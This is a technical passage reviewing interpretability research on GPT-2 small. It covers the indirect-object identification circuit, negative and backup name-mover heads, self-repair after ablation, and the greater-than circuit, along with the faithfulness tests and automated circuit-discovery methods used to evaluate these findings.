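The first round of path patching also revealed two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, whose replacement raises the logit difference. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers because they lower the scores of the names they attend to. It seems odd for a model to contain heads that work against the right answer, and the narrow task does not adequately explain them.

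McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found the reason by studying head 10.7 on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love" because it has just occurred. The head attends to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. On average, this makes the model's predictions more accurate. In the Mary-and-John sentence, however, the earlier layers copy the correct name, so the head lowers the score of the right answer.

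McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head this account covers. They removed everything in its direct effect except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the direct effect entirely:

share explained = 1 − (change when only copy suppression remains / change when nothing remains)

The result was 76.9%. This test is much broader than the one the name movers passed, because it covers the head's behaviour on general text and not only on sentences from 15 templates.

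Negative heads may work differently in other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) describes a similar circuit in GPT-2 medium, but the one active negative head in that circuit seems to lower the repeated name's logit directly, which would help the model predict the other name.

### Testing the 26-head circuit

The complete circuit has seven groups of heads. It includes the heads found in the main search, three heads with less regular attention patterns, and eight backup heads that have little effect unless the name movers are removed.

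| Group | Heads | Attention in the example | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" to first "John" | lets induction heads find "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" to first "John" | signals the repeat and its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" to "went" | signals the position of the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" to second "John" | steers name movers away from "John" |
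| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" to "Mary" | raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" to names | lowers the names it attends to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly "to" to names, with varied preferences | mostly replaces missing name movers |

(The abstract in the conference listing gives 28 heads, but the full paper counts 26.)

Wang and colleagues tested faithfulness by keeping these heads, each at the position where it does its work, and replacing all other head outputs with their averages over contrast prompts. If F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model M and F(C) that of the circuit C, the measure is the gap between them:

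|F(M) − F(C)| = 0.46

That is 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference.

The circuit consists of 26 attention heads and no MLPs, but all the MLPs stayed active in this test. Removing the first MLP from the full model reverses the preference between the two names, and removing all the others together brings the logit difference to −1.1. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions but leaves much of the processing at each position unexplained.

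Faithfulness also can't show that the circuit has the right heads. The researchers built a naive circuit without the negative heads, the backup heads and the three irregular ones. It has 13 heads, half as many as the larger circuit, and its gap to the full model was only 0.1. Leaving out the negative heads raises the logit difference and leaving out the backup heads lowers it, so the two omissions may partly cancel. The researchers argue for the larger circuit on the basis of completeness, which requires the circuit to match the full model even after the same heads are removed from both.

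Minimality checks for members that do no work. Removing a single head and measuring the damage would be too strict, since a head can look useless only because another does the same job. Wang and colleagues therefore allowed themselves to remove a set of other heads K first. For a head v, the minimality score is

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

and v passes if some choice of K makes the score large enough. With the other three S-inhibition heads already gone, removing 7.9 lowers the circuit's logit difference from 0.92 to 0.24, a score of 0.68. At the other extreme, the backup head 9.0 takes it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after the researchers have removed all the name movers and negative heads. Every head reached at least 1% of the original logit difference, which is a low bar when the researchers can choose a favourable K for each head.

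*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applies a stricter test to the connections between components, comparing the effect of removing each connection with a reference distribution. An induction circuit passed, but the indirect-object identification circuit failed because a few of its connections could be removed with little effect on performance.

The faithfulness result depends on the replacement values too. Zhang and colleagues retested the 26 heads on a scale where an empty circuit scores 0 and the full model scores 1. The circuit scored 0.956 with averages as replacements but 0.644 with values from individual three-name prompts. Those prompts could also contain different places and objects, so their values brought in more unrelated variation than averages do. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that Wang and colleagues specified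 the circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. This leaves all connections between the remaining heads intact, including any outside the circuit.

An average can also hide disagreement on individual prompts. With average replacements, the circuit in Zhang and colleagues' test made the same choice as the model on more than 99% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 15% of those it got wrong. The circuit does not fully explain the model, because it gives the correct name on most of the prompts where the model makes an error.

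They restored omitted heads at particular positions to find what was missing. On a separate set of 26,000 prompts with 225 errors, adding 63 combinations of head and position raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75%, while agreement on the correct prompts fell by less than half a percentage point. Random additions of the same kind reproduced at most 41% of the errors.

Many of the 137 newly reproduced errors depend on the object in the sentence. In a sentence about giving someone a bone, for instance, the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from "bone" with information from "snack". Such replacements restored the right name in 107 of the errors. In 120 of the 137, giving the original circuit's name movers the altered signal from the S-inhibition heads was enough to make them copy the wrong name. The errors thus mostly pass through heads that Wang and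 colleagues had already identified, but they begin with inputs that the circuit leaves out.

### Writing a name and choosing it

The evidence that the three name movers copy names is strong, and other methods lead to some of the same heads. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) describes a search using sparse autoencoders that found name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. The S-inhibition and previous-token heads it found overlap only partly with those identified originally.

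The choice between the names happens earlier and involves more heads. Altering the outputs of the S-inhibition heads made unaltered name movers write "John", and removing all four S-inhibition heads from the circuit left almost no preference for either name. Yet each of these heads can look unimportant alone. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports that a common automated method gives them low scores and drops some of them when searching for a small circuit. Such a search could therefore miss heads that select the answer, even if it finds the ones that write it.

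*Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found that Pythia models, which come with snapshots from throughout training, learn to copy names before they learn to suppress the repeated name. At its lowest point during training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name on only 32% of prompts.

The term "name-mover heads" accurately describes three heads that write the answer, but they do not perform the task by themselves. The full model also depends on them less than their direct effects suggest. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

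## Why removing the name-mover heads barely changes the answer

Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers together to check whether they had missed any other heads of the same kind, and were surprised that the drop was only 5%.

The researchers repeated their path patching with the three name-mover heads removed. Other heads that had barely raised the right name's score now raised it substantially. The two negative name movers lowered it less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Researchers call this kind of recovery self-repair, meaning that later components' contributions change after an ablation and make up for part of the loss.

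### The eight backup heads

Wang and colleagues called eight heads "backup name movers". These heads had a direct effect of more than 2% after the ablation and did not already belong to another group. Wang and colleagues call the choice arbitrary and report that a different selection would hardly change the circuit's behaviour.

The eight heads behave differently from one another. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 closely resemble name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and promotes that name, while head 9.7 attends to the second "John".

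The word "backup" is also misleading for heads 9.0 and 9.7. They are in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so removing the name movers cannot change their output.

### A test that removes heads from both circuit and model

A circuit can pass the faithfulness test without its backups. If either of two separate circuits can produce the answer alone, a researcher who finds only one will still measure perfect faithfulness.

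The completeness test looks for such omissions by removing a set of heads K from both the circuit C and the full model M:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small

The naive 13-head circuit fails the completeness test when K, the set of heads removed from both the circuit and the full model, consists of the three name movers. The full model keeps 95% of its logit difference, but the naive circuit has no heads left that write the name.

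A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and the larger circuit stayed close to the model each time. They then built sets greedily, choosing heads one by one to make the gap between the circuit and the model as large as possible. This produced gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

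The worst sets mixed heads from several groups in no obvious pattern, and the greedy search found similarly large gaps for the naive circuit. Adding the backup heads therefore makes the circuit match the model under the most natural ablations, but the resulting 26 heads do not match it under every ablation.

### Self-repair in other models

Self-repair also occurs outside GPT-2 small. McGrath and colleagues found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family and named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with its output on other prompts, then measured how the direct effects of later layers changed.

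In their examples, removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLPs, which often lower the score of the token the model is about to predict, also lowered it less when the attention layer that promoted this token was removed. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The attention layers' share of the compensation was larger when the removed layer was early in the network, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of it came from MLPs.

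Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text, using models from several families. They define the amount of repair as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effects were largest. The repair was incomplete on average, but across tokens it ranged from close to zero to more than the head's original contribution, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction. For some heads, the size of the direct effect barely predicted how much damage the ablation would do.

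### Is dropout the cause?

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads result from dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. Dropout favours networks that develop substitutes, since any part may be missing at a given step.

However, the Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still shows self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conclude that this disproves the dropout hypothesis. The result shows that self-repair can develop without dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the effect in GPT-2 small. Training the same model with and without dropout would test this.

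If dropout isn't needed, it is puzzling that a model should be robust to damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training itself occasionally breaks components, which would reward robustness much as dropout does. Much of what looks like repair may also be a side effect of something else.

### Rescaling and erasure

One such side effect comes from LayerNorm, the division by σ just before the model computes logits. A head that strongly promotes the right token usually points in a similar direction to other components, so removing it tends to make the residual stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If σ′ is the size after the ablation, and no other component changes its output, Rushing and Nanda show that

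change in logit = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original logit + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and σ/σ′ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. This is less than half the expected drop of 0.5, even though no other component has compensated for the head's removal.

In one head of Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Across models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. They warn that this estimate is rough, because repair as a share of the direct effect often takes extreme values and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%.

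Rescaling should matter less for the name movers because it multiplies a logit difference of about 3.5 rather than a whole logit of 15. The same 2% would add only 0.07.

A second mechanism is erasure, in which a later component cancels part of an earlier one's output. If an early head adds 1 to the right token's logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the head also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Head 10.7 fits this pattern, since it suppresses names that earlier heads have promoted.

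Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons differ between prompts, though. In a similar experiment on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

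Neither mechanism explains why a backup head would start copying names. Rushing and Nanda offer a more speculative explanation, which they call iterative inference. In this account, each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. The first head able to supply a name does so and leaves a signal that the name has been supplied. If that head is removed, the name is still missing, so a later head with the same ability supplies it.

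Two observations support this idea. Backup heads copy names on some ordinary text even when the model is intact, so they do more than compensate for missing name movers. They also begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. However, Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair, so the idea may not apply to every head.

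### Finding backups by removing the name movers first

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads by accident. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turned the discovery into a search method. They ablate each candidate head twice, once with the name movers present and once with them removed, and score the head by how much its effect grows. With invented numbers, the scores look like this:

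| Type of head | Effect with name movers present | Effect with name movers removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Important in both conditions | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by the probability that the intact model gave it. This measure does not require the researcher to specify the right answer.

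A simple model shows why the second condition can be necessary. Let q be 1 if the name movers are present and 0 if they are not, let b be the same for the backup, and let the strength of the right answer be

q + (1 − q) × b

When q is 1, the strength is 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup changes nothing and can't distinguish it from an irrelevant head. When q is 0, the strength equals b, so the answer depends entirely on the backup.

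Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the name movers and checked how high the eight known backups ranked. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. Their method scored 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best standard method of estimating a head's importance in the intact model and 0.758 for measuring effects only after the name movers were removed. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage gave an average score of 0.40, slightly worse than guessing.

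The ranking is weaker near the top, with only four of the eight known backups in the first eight places. These backups are also an easy test, because Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the same three heads. Repeating the original measurement of changes in direct effect recovers them even better, at 0.971.

The real backups are easier to detect than the one in the simple model. Gong and colleagues also ranked heads, without removing anything, by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, and this ranking scored 0.93. However, ablating the heads chosen this way was less successful at reproducing the effect of ablating the known backups.

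Further experiments confirmed that the backups do some of the repair. Removing the name movers raised the backups' combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, while the model's logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Holding the backups at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The backups kept about 80% of their growth in effect when LayerNorm's rescaling factors were fixed, so LayerNorm was not responsible for most of the change.

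The baseline of 2.57 is well below Wang and colleagues' 3.56 for the same model, probably because the prompts differ. Gong and colleagues used a single template, which always names the recipient first, with 96 prompts in each of four samples. Wang and colleagues averaged over 15 templates with the names in both orders. Gong and colleagues also replaced the heads' outputs with zeros instead of averages, which may help explain why the drop was 11% here and 5% in the original. The ablation method can't affect the baselines, because both come from the intact model.

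They also tested whether adding their method's top eight heads makes the circuit more complete. When they removed the name movers from both the full model and a circuit without backups, the two responses differed by 0.47. Adding the known backups to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.30, and adding the method's top eight heads reduced it to 0.24. This test is much easier than the greedy search because it removes only one set of heads.

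The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests on several mechanisms, the scores correlated positively with measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Compensation as opposition that was already there

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensating components already oppose the signal in the intact model, and that ablating the signal's source lifts this opposition. They reject the idea that these components switch on when something is missing.

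An ordinary ablation cannot distinguish the two accounts, because it compares only two states. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps along their dose scale, from +1 for the original prompt to −1 for its matched opposite. A component that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. A component that always opposes the signal should change steadily. They found that a straight line describes the response well:

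E(λ) = own + γ × λ

Here λ is the dose and E is the component's contribution to the right answer. The constant "own" is its contribution at the midpoint, and the slope γ is how much that contribution changes with the signal. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, because its contribution falls as the signal increases.

One example is a neuron in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B, on the task of judging whether a statement is true. For true statements, own is −0.332 and γ is −0.727:

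| Dose of the upstream signal | Calculation | Neuron's contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −0.332 − 0.727 | −1.06 |
| +0.5 | −0.332 − 0.364 | −0.70 |
| 0 (signal removed) | −0.332 | −0.33 |
| −1 (signal reversed) | −0.332 + 0.727 | +0.40 |

The neuron opposes the upstream neurons at each dose. At dose −1, they favour the wrong verdict, so opposing them supports the right one. A researcher who compared only the intact model with the model at dose 0 would see the neuron's contribution improve by 0.73 and might mistake it for a backup.

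Across four models, Ahmad and colleagues measured 81 neurons and other directions that the upstream signal could reach. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of +1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5 with a median error of 9% of each component's range.

They then turned to the Mary-and-John task. They changed the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9, using 300 pairs of sentences with the two names exchanged, and measured ten heads in the last two layers:

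| Head | Group in the original circuit | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | None | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | no, curved |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | no, nearly flat |
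| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | no, nearly flat |

(Ahmad and colleagues label head 11.6 a backup, but it is not one of the original eight.)

Seven of the ten heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. Head 11.10's response is curved because it receives the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7. When the researchers fixed head 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 also became a straight line.

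Head 10.7 has the steepest slope, about seven times the next largest. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 closely resemble name movers but hardly respond. So most of the compensation in this experiment seems to come from the negative head opposing the answer less, and little from heads that replace the missing ones. The backup heads contributed more in Gong and colleagues' experiments, but they removed all three name movers by setting their outputs to zero, whereas Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 free to respond.

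The word "opposition" can also mislead, because the backup heads as a group added 0.57 to the logit difference in Gong and colleagues' intact model, and so supported the right answer even with the name movers in place. For heads like these, a negative slope means only that they add less when the name movers' signal is stronger. They can still be called backups, as long as the term doesn't imply that they turn on only when the name movers are removed.

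Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- The extra doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. A quadratic curve predicted the held-out doses in the true-or-false task more accurately.
- The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1.
- The main experiments cover one task and a single answer position, and the name task adds only ten heads in one small model.
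- The result for GPT-2 small depends partly on the measurement at +1. Without it, two of the seven heads no longer qualify, and a head that the intervention cannot reach does.

Their claim to have found a single explanation for self-repair is harder to accept. Rushing and Nanda concluded that one was unlikely, partly because the amount of repair differs so much between tokens. The law describes averages over many prompts. Some of the variation may come from ablation itself, because replacing a head's output with an average gives a different dose on each prompt. For head 9.6, the dose fell outside the range from −1 to +1 in 40% of the sentence pairs. Even so, the law does not explain why training produces so many counterweights.

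### Interpreting a small effect

On all these accounts, a component with a small total effect may still be important. McGrath and colleagues even suggest that more important components are more likely to be robust to ablation. Anyone who calls a component important therefore has to specify whether they mean its direct effect or its total effect.

Rushing and Nanda think the problem is manageable for researchers who only want to know which components belong to a circuit. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, and repair on ordinary text is incomplete, so the main ones still stand out. Components near the threshold for inclusion are easier to misclassify. But on a narrow task, repair can be almost complete, as it is with the name movers, and a search by total effect alone could then miss even the main components.

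Measuring direct effects avoids this problem for components that write to the output. Ablating components together can reveal the rest. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and the eight backups at once, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

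## The greater-than circuit

Induction heads and name movers copy a token that is already in the prompt. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number that isn't in the prompt, and any two-digit number above 32 is correct. Hanna and colleagues traced this ability to four late MLPs and seven attention heads that supply them with the start year.

### The task and its two scores

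The prompts vary the noun, the century and the start year. The 120 nouns all name things that can last for some time, such as "siege" or "marriage".

GPT-2's tokenizer limits which years the task can use. It splits a rare year like 1732 into "17" and "32", but keeps frequent years, including 1700 and those of the 20th century, as single tokens, so 1700 never appears as "17" followed by "00" in ordinary text. The researchers excluded single-token years as start years. They also excluded the first and last two-token year of each century, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong ending that could occur in normal text.

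Let s be the last two digits of the start year, and p(y) the probability that the model gives to the two-digit ending y. The main score is

probability difference = (sum of p(y) for y > s) − (sum of p(y) for y ≤ s)

Suppose the start year is 1796, and the model gives 40% to "97", 25% to "98", 15% to "99", 10% to all lower endings together and the remaining 10% to tokens that are not two-digit numbers. The probability difference is then 80% − 10% = 70%.

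A model that always answered "99" would score 100% without using the start year at all. Hanna and colleagues therefore added a second score:

cutoff sharpness = p(s + 1) − p(s − 1)

If "95" gets 2% in the example, the cutoff sharpness is 40% − 2% = 38%. The model that always answers "99" would score zero for every start year except 98.

On 10,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a probability difference of 81.7% and a cutoff sharpness of 6.0%. The sharpness is low because the model spreads its probability over many valid years. The probabilities drop again 15 to 20 years after the start year. Hanna and colleagues suggest this is because the model has learned how long events like wars and dynasties usually last.

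### What the contrast prompts change

The contrast prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with 01, as in "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17". The rest of the sentence stays the same, so the experiments don't show how the model determines that a two-digit number should come next.

When a component that normally favours endings above 32 gets this input, it favours endings above 01 instead, including the wrong endings from 02 to 32. This does more harm when the start year is late in the century, since the component then favours more wrong endings (94 for 1795, but only four for 1705). Late start years therefore probably contribute more than early ones to the average effects in the paper.

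Hanna and colleagues found that the heads also attend less to the start year when it ends in 01, which weakens the greater-than behaviour on the contrast prompts. The replacement values therefore carry a weaker signal as well as a different one.

### From the start year to the later years

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first used path patching to replace each component's direct contribution to the logits at the last position. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 mattered most. Since the start year is several tokens back, some heads must bring it forward to these MLPs.

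The researchers then looked for components that act through these MLPs. Each MLP relied heavily on those before it. MLP 9 also relied on head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11. (Two figure captions in the paper name heads 7.11 and 8.10 instead of 7.10 and 8.11. The main text is probably right, because an appendix describes 7.11 as a head outside the circuit, and *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) also lists 7.10 and 8.11.)

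At the last position, the heads attend to the final two digits of the start year. The researchers converted each head's output into logits and found that, for a start year of 1732, "32" gained more than any other token in the vocabulary. Outputting "32" would be wrong, but the later MLPs use it as input and raise the logits of larger endings.

The same method shows that the MLPs have different effects. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores of the endings above the start year and lower the rest. MLP 11 mostly raises the scores of roughly the first 50 years after the start year. MLP 8's output marks the start year, much as the heads' outputs do, but doesn't separate the endings above it from those below.

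The researchers then measured how much of each MLP's effect reaches the output directly and how much passes through later MLPs in the circuit:

| MLP | Drop in performance, direct route replaced | Drop in performance, routes through later MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 14% | 39% |
| 9 | 28% | 32% |
| 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 8 mainly supplies input to the others, MLP 10 mainly contributes directly to the output, and MLP 9 does both about equally. MLP 11 is in the last layer, so all of its effect is direct. The percentages are not shares of a whole, because performance can fall by more than 100% if a damaged model gives the wrong years more probability than the right ones. The three direct drops already add up to 98% without MLP 11.

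An appendix traces the signal further back. The heads get their information from the start year's position, after MLPs 0 to 3 and three layer-0 heads have processed it there.

### Keeping the circuit and replacing it

To test whether the circuit is sufficient, Hanna and colleagues fed the original prompt through the circuit's routes and the contrast prompt through all others. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's 81.7%. The cutoff became slightly sharper, at 8%.

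In this test the seven heads still received everything that the early layers compute from the original prompt. The extended circuit, which also specifies the early components, reached 71.5%, but it leaves the heads' queries untouched, which help determine how much attention the start year gets. Giving contrast input to both the queries and the keys (the other half of the attention score) lowers performance by 15% relative to the smaller circuit.

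The necessity test reverses the arrangement, so the circuit receives the contrast prompt and the rest of the model receives the original. The probability difference fell to −36.6%. If the model had no information about the start year and spread its probability evenly over all 100 endings, the score would average close to zero. The negative score means that the model now gives more probability to endings that are too early, as expected if it is using 1701 as the start year. The test shows that the circuit controls the answer, but part of the drop comes from supplying a wrong start year, not just from removing the right one.

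*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that replacing the greater-than circuit with contrast values did more damage than replacing the entire model with them. This did not happen with zero ablation. The paper concludes that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge the circuit's quality.

Hanna and colleagues also tested other circuits of similar size and location. Performance was very low if a circuit contained none of the original heads or none of the original MLPs. If a circuit kept at least one complete path from the start year to the output, each additional component it shared with the original improved performance, and MLPs improved it most.

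The greater-than result localises a behaviour to a group of components that includes a third of the model's MLPs. No single head or MLP in the group performs the task.

### Inside MLP 10

Hanna and colleagues looked for a smaller unit within MLP 10, which has the largest direct effect of the three in the table. An MLP consists of neurons, 3,072 of them in each layer of GPT-2 small. Each neuron computes one number from the residual stream, called its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number. A neuron's direct contribution to the score of ending y is therefore, apart from the final rescaling,

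contribution = a(s) × w(y)

where the activation a depends on the start year and the pattern w does not. This rules out a single greater-than neuron. The start year can make the pattern stronger, weaker or negative, but it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 75.

Two neurons with different patterns can do this together. In the invented example below, neuron P lowers the endings 00–49 by 1 and raises 50–99 by 1, and neuron Q lowers 50–79 by 2. P is active for both start years, and Q only for the later one.

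| Start year | Active neurons | Endings 00–49 | Endings 50–79 | Endings 80–99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1749 | P | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1779 | P and Q | −1 | −1 | +1 |

When the researchers replaced the neurons' direct contributions one at a time, most replacements had almost no effect. Among the ten neurons that mattered most, one raises late endings whatever the start year, and another lowers all endings when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century, where few right answers remain. The ten neurons' contributions add up to a rough greater-than pattern. Adding up the top 100 or 200 makes the pattern clearer, with a visible step between the start year and the year after it, so many neurons that seem negligible alone still contribute.

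*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a more compact description. A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to produce the same output from the same input while using only a few of its many features at a time. Each feature, like a neuron, has an activation and a fixed output vector.

The researchers trained a transcoder for MLP 10 and ran the model on all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The features whose activations varied most across these prompts responded to start years within a certain range and made later end years more likely. They received input through attention head 9.1 from layer 0 features for two-digit numbers. The same connections can be found from the weights alone, without running a prompt. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

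They then kept only the top features or the top neurons and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons, and a handful of features recovered most of the original performance. Performance dropped sharply when the 24th feature was added. This feature raises all endings about equally, and the researchers also report results without it.

The comparison favours features, but a transcoder only approximates the MLP, and even the complete transcoder did not recover the model's full performance. So the explanation in terms of year ranges may describe the transcoder better than it describes the MLP.

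### An ordered representation without a clear role

The residual stream appears to represent start years in order, which looks like the ideal input for a greater-than computation. Hanna and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the vectors entering MLP 8 for 97 start years. Plotted along the top two directions, the points run clockwise in order of year. The outputs of head 7.10 are similarly ordered, but those of head 7.8, which is not part of the circuit, are not.

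This order already exists in the initial vectors of the year tokens, so the heads do not have to create it. The exception is 02 to 09, which form a separate cluster.

The MLPs do not seem to rely mainly on this curve to read the year. When the researchers ablated the dimensions they had found, performance hardly changed. They also used LEACE, a method that erases all the information about a property that a linear map could extract, to remove the start year from the heads' outputs. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%, which Hanna and colleagues call only slightly lower. A loss of 17 percentage points is not trivial, but most of the behaviour remained even though a linear map could no longer recover the year from those outputs.

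The MLPs may therefore depend on information in a form that these methods don't capture. Hanna and colleagues note that the circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads deliver the start year and the MLPs make the endings they have memorised as later more likely. Such a table would not need an ordered curve, and features that respond to ranges of years would suit it well. They place the mechanism between memorisation and general arithmetic, partly because the circuit also produces later years on some prompts that call for earlier ones.

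### Automated searches for the same circuit

The greater-than circuit has become a standard test for programs that search for circuits, because researchers can compare their output with an answer found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) still use it.

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* introduced ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the model from output to input. At each component, it replaces one incoming connection at a time with its value on the contrast prompt, and deletes the connection if the replacement changes the chosen measure by less than a threshold. One run kept 68 of about 32,000 connections. All 68 belonged to the circuit found by hand, and they included all five of its component types.

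The successful run used the probability difference as its measure, but across all thresholds this measure separated the circuit's connections from the rest no better than guessing (ROC-AUC 0.461). Measuring the change in the model's whole output distribution instead gave an ROC-AUC of 0.853. The researchers warn that a search guided by a task score can find a circuit that performs the task better than the model does, and so misrepresents the model.

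The reference answer is also partly their own reconstruction. The original circuit includes all the earlier connections to the heads' queries, which would have made up more than half of the total. They replaced these with connections from the early MLPs and arrived at 262 connections. This version scored 72% on prompts where the full model scored 84%.

ACDC is slow because it runs the model again for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate:

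estimated change = (value on contrast prompt − value on original prompt) · gradient

The gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in the connection's value. Computing it for all connections takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Averaged over three tasks, including greater-than, this method recovered the reference circuits better than ACDC. But its estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects on the one task where Syed and colleagues checked them. A method can apparently find roughly the right connections while misjudging how much each one matters.

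The straight-line estimate fails when the score is flat near the original value but changes further away. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov therefore averaged the gradient over five steps between the contrast prompt and the original. They compared the resulting circuits with those from the simpler estimate on six tasks, again including greater-than. Both methods found circuits that shared most of their components with reference circuits, but those found with the averaged gradient were more faithful overall. Overlap with a known circuit is therefore weak evidence that a search has found the right connections.

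Newer corrections to attribution patching still leave errors on this task. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) compares the five heads each method ranks highest with the five that matter most when researchers replace their outputs. In GPT-2, the simple estimate recovered 70.1% of the heads that matter most, and a second-order correction recovered 83.2%. In Pythia-410M, a correction raised the figure from 76.0% to 80.4%.

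### A circuit with parts to spare

The choice of heads in the published circuit is partly arbitrary, since a different selection performs almost equally well. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* reports a score of 0.761 for heads found by a search that considers only heads and leaves the MLPs in place. The heads from the original circuit score 0.768, or 0.727 when most MLPs outside the circuit are also ablated.

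*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* put the greater-than circuit through the test of single connections that the indirect-object identification circuit failed, and through two other strict tests:

- The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the performance of the intact model.

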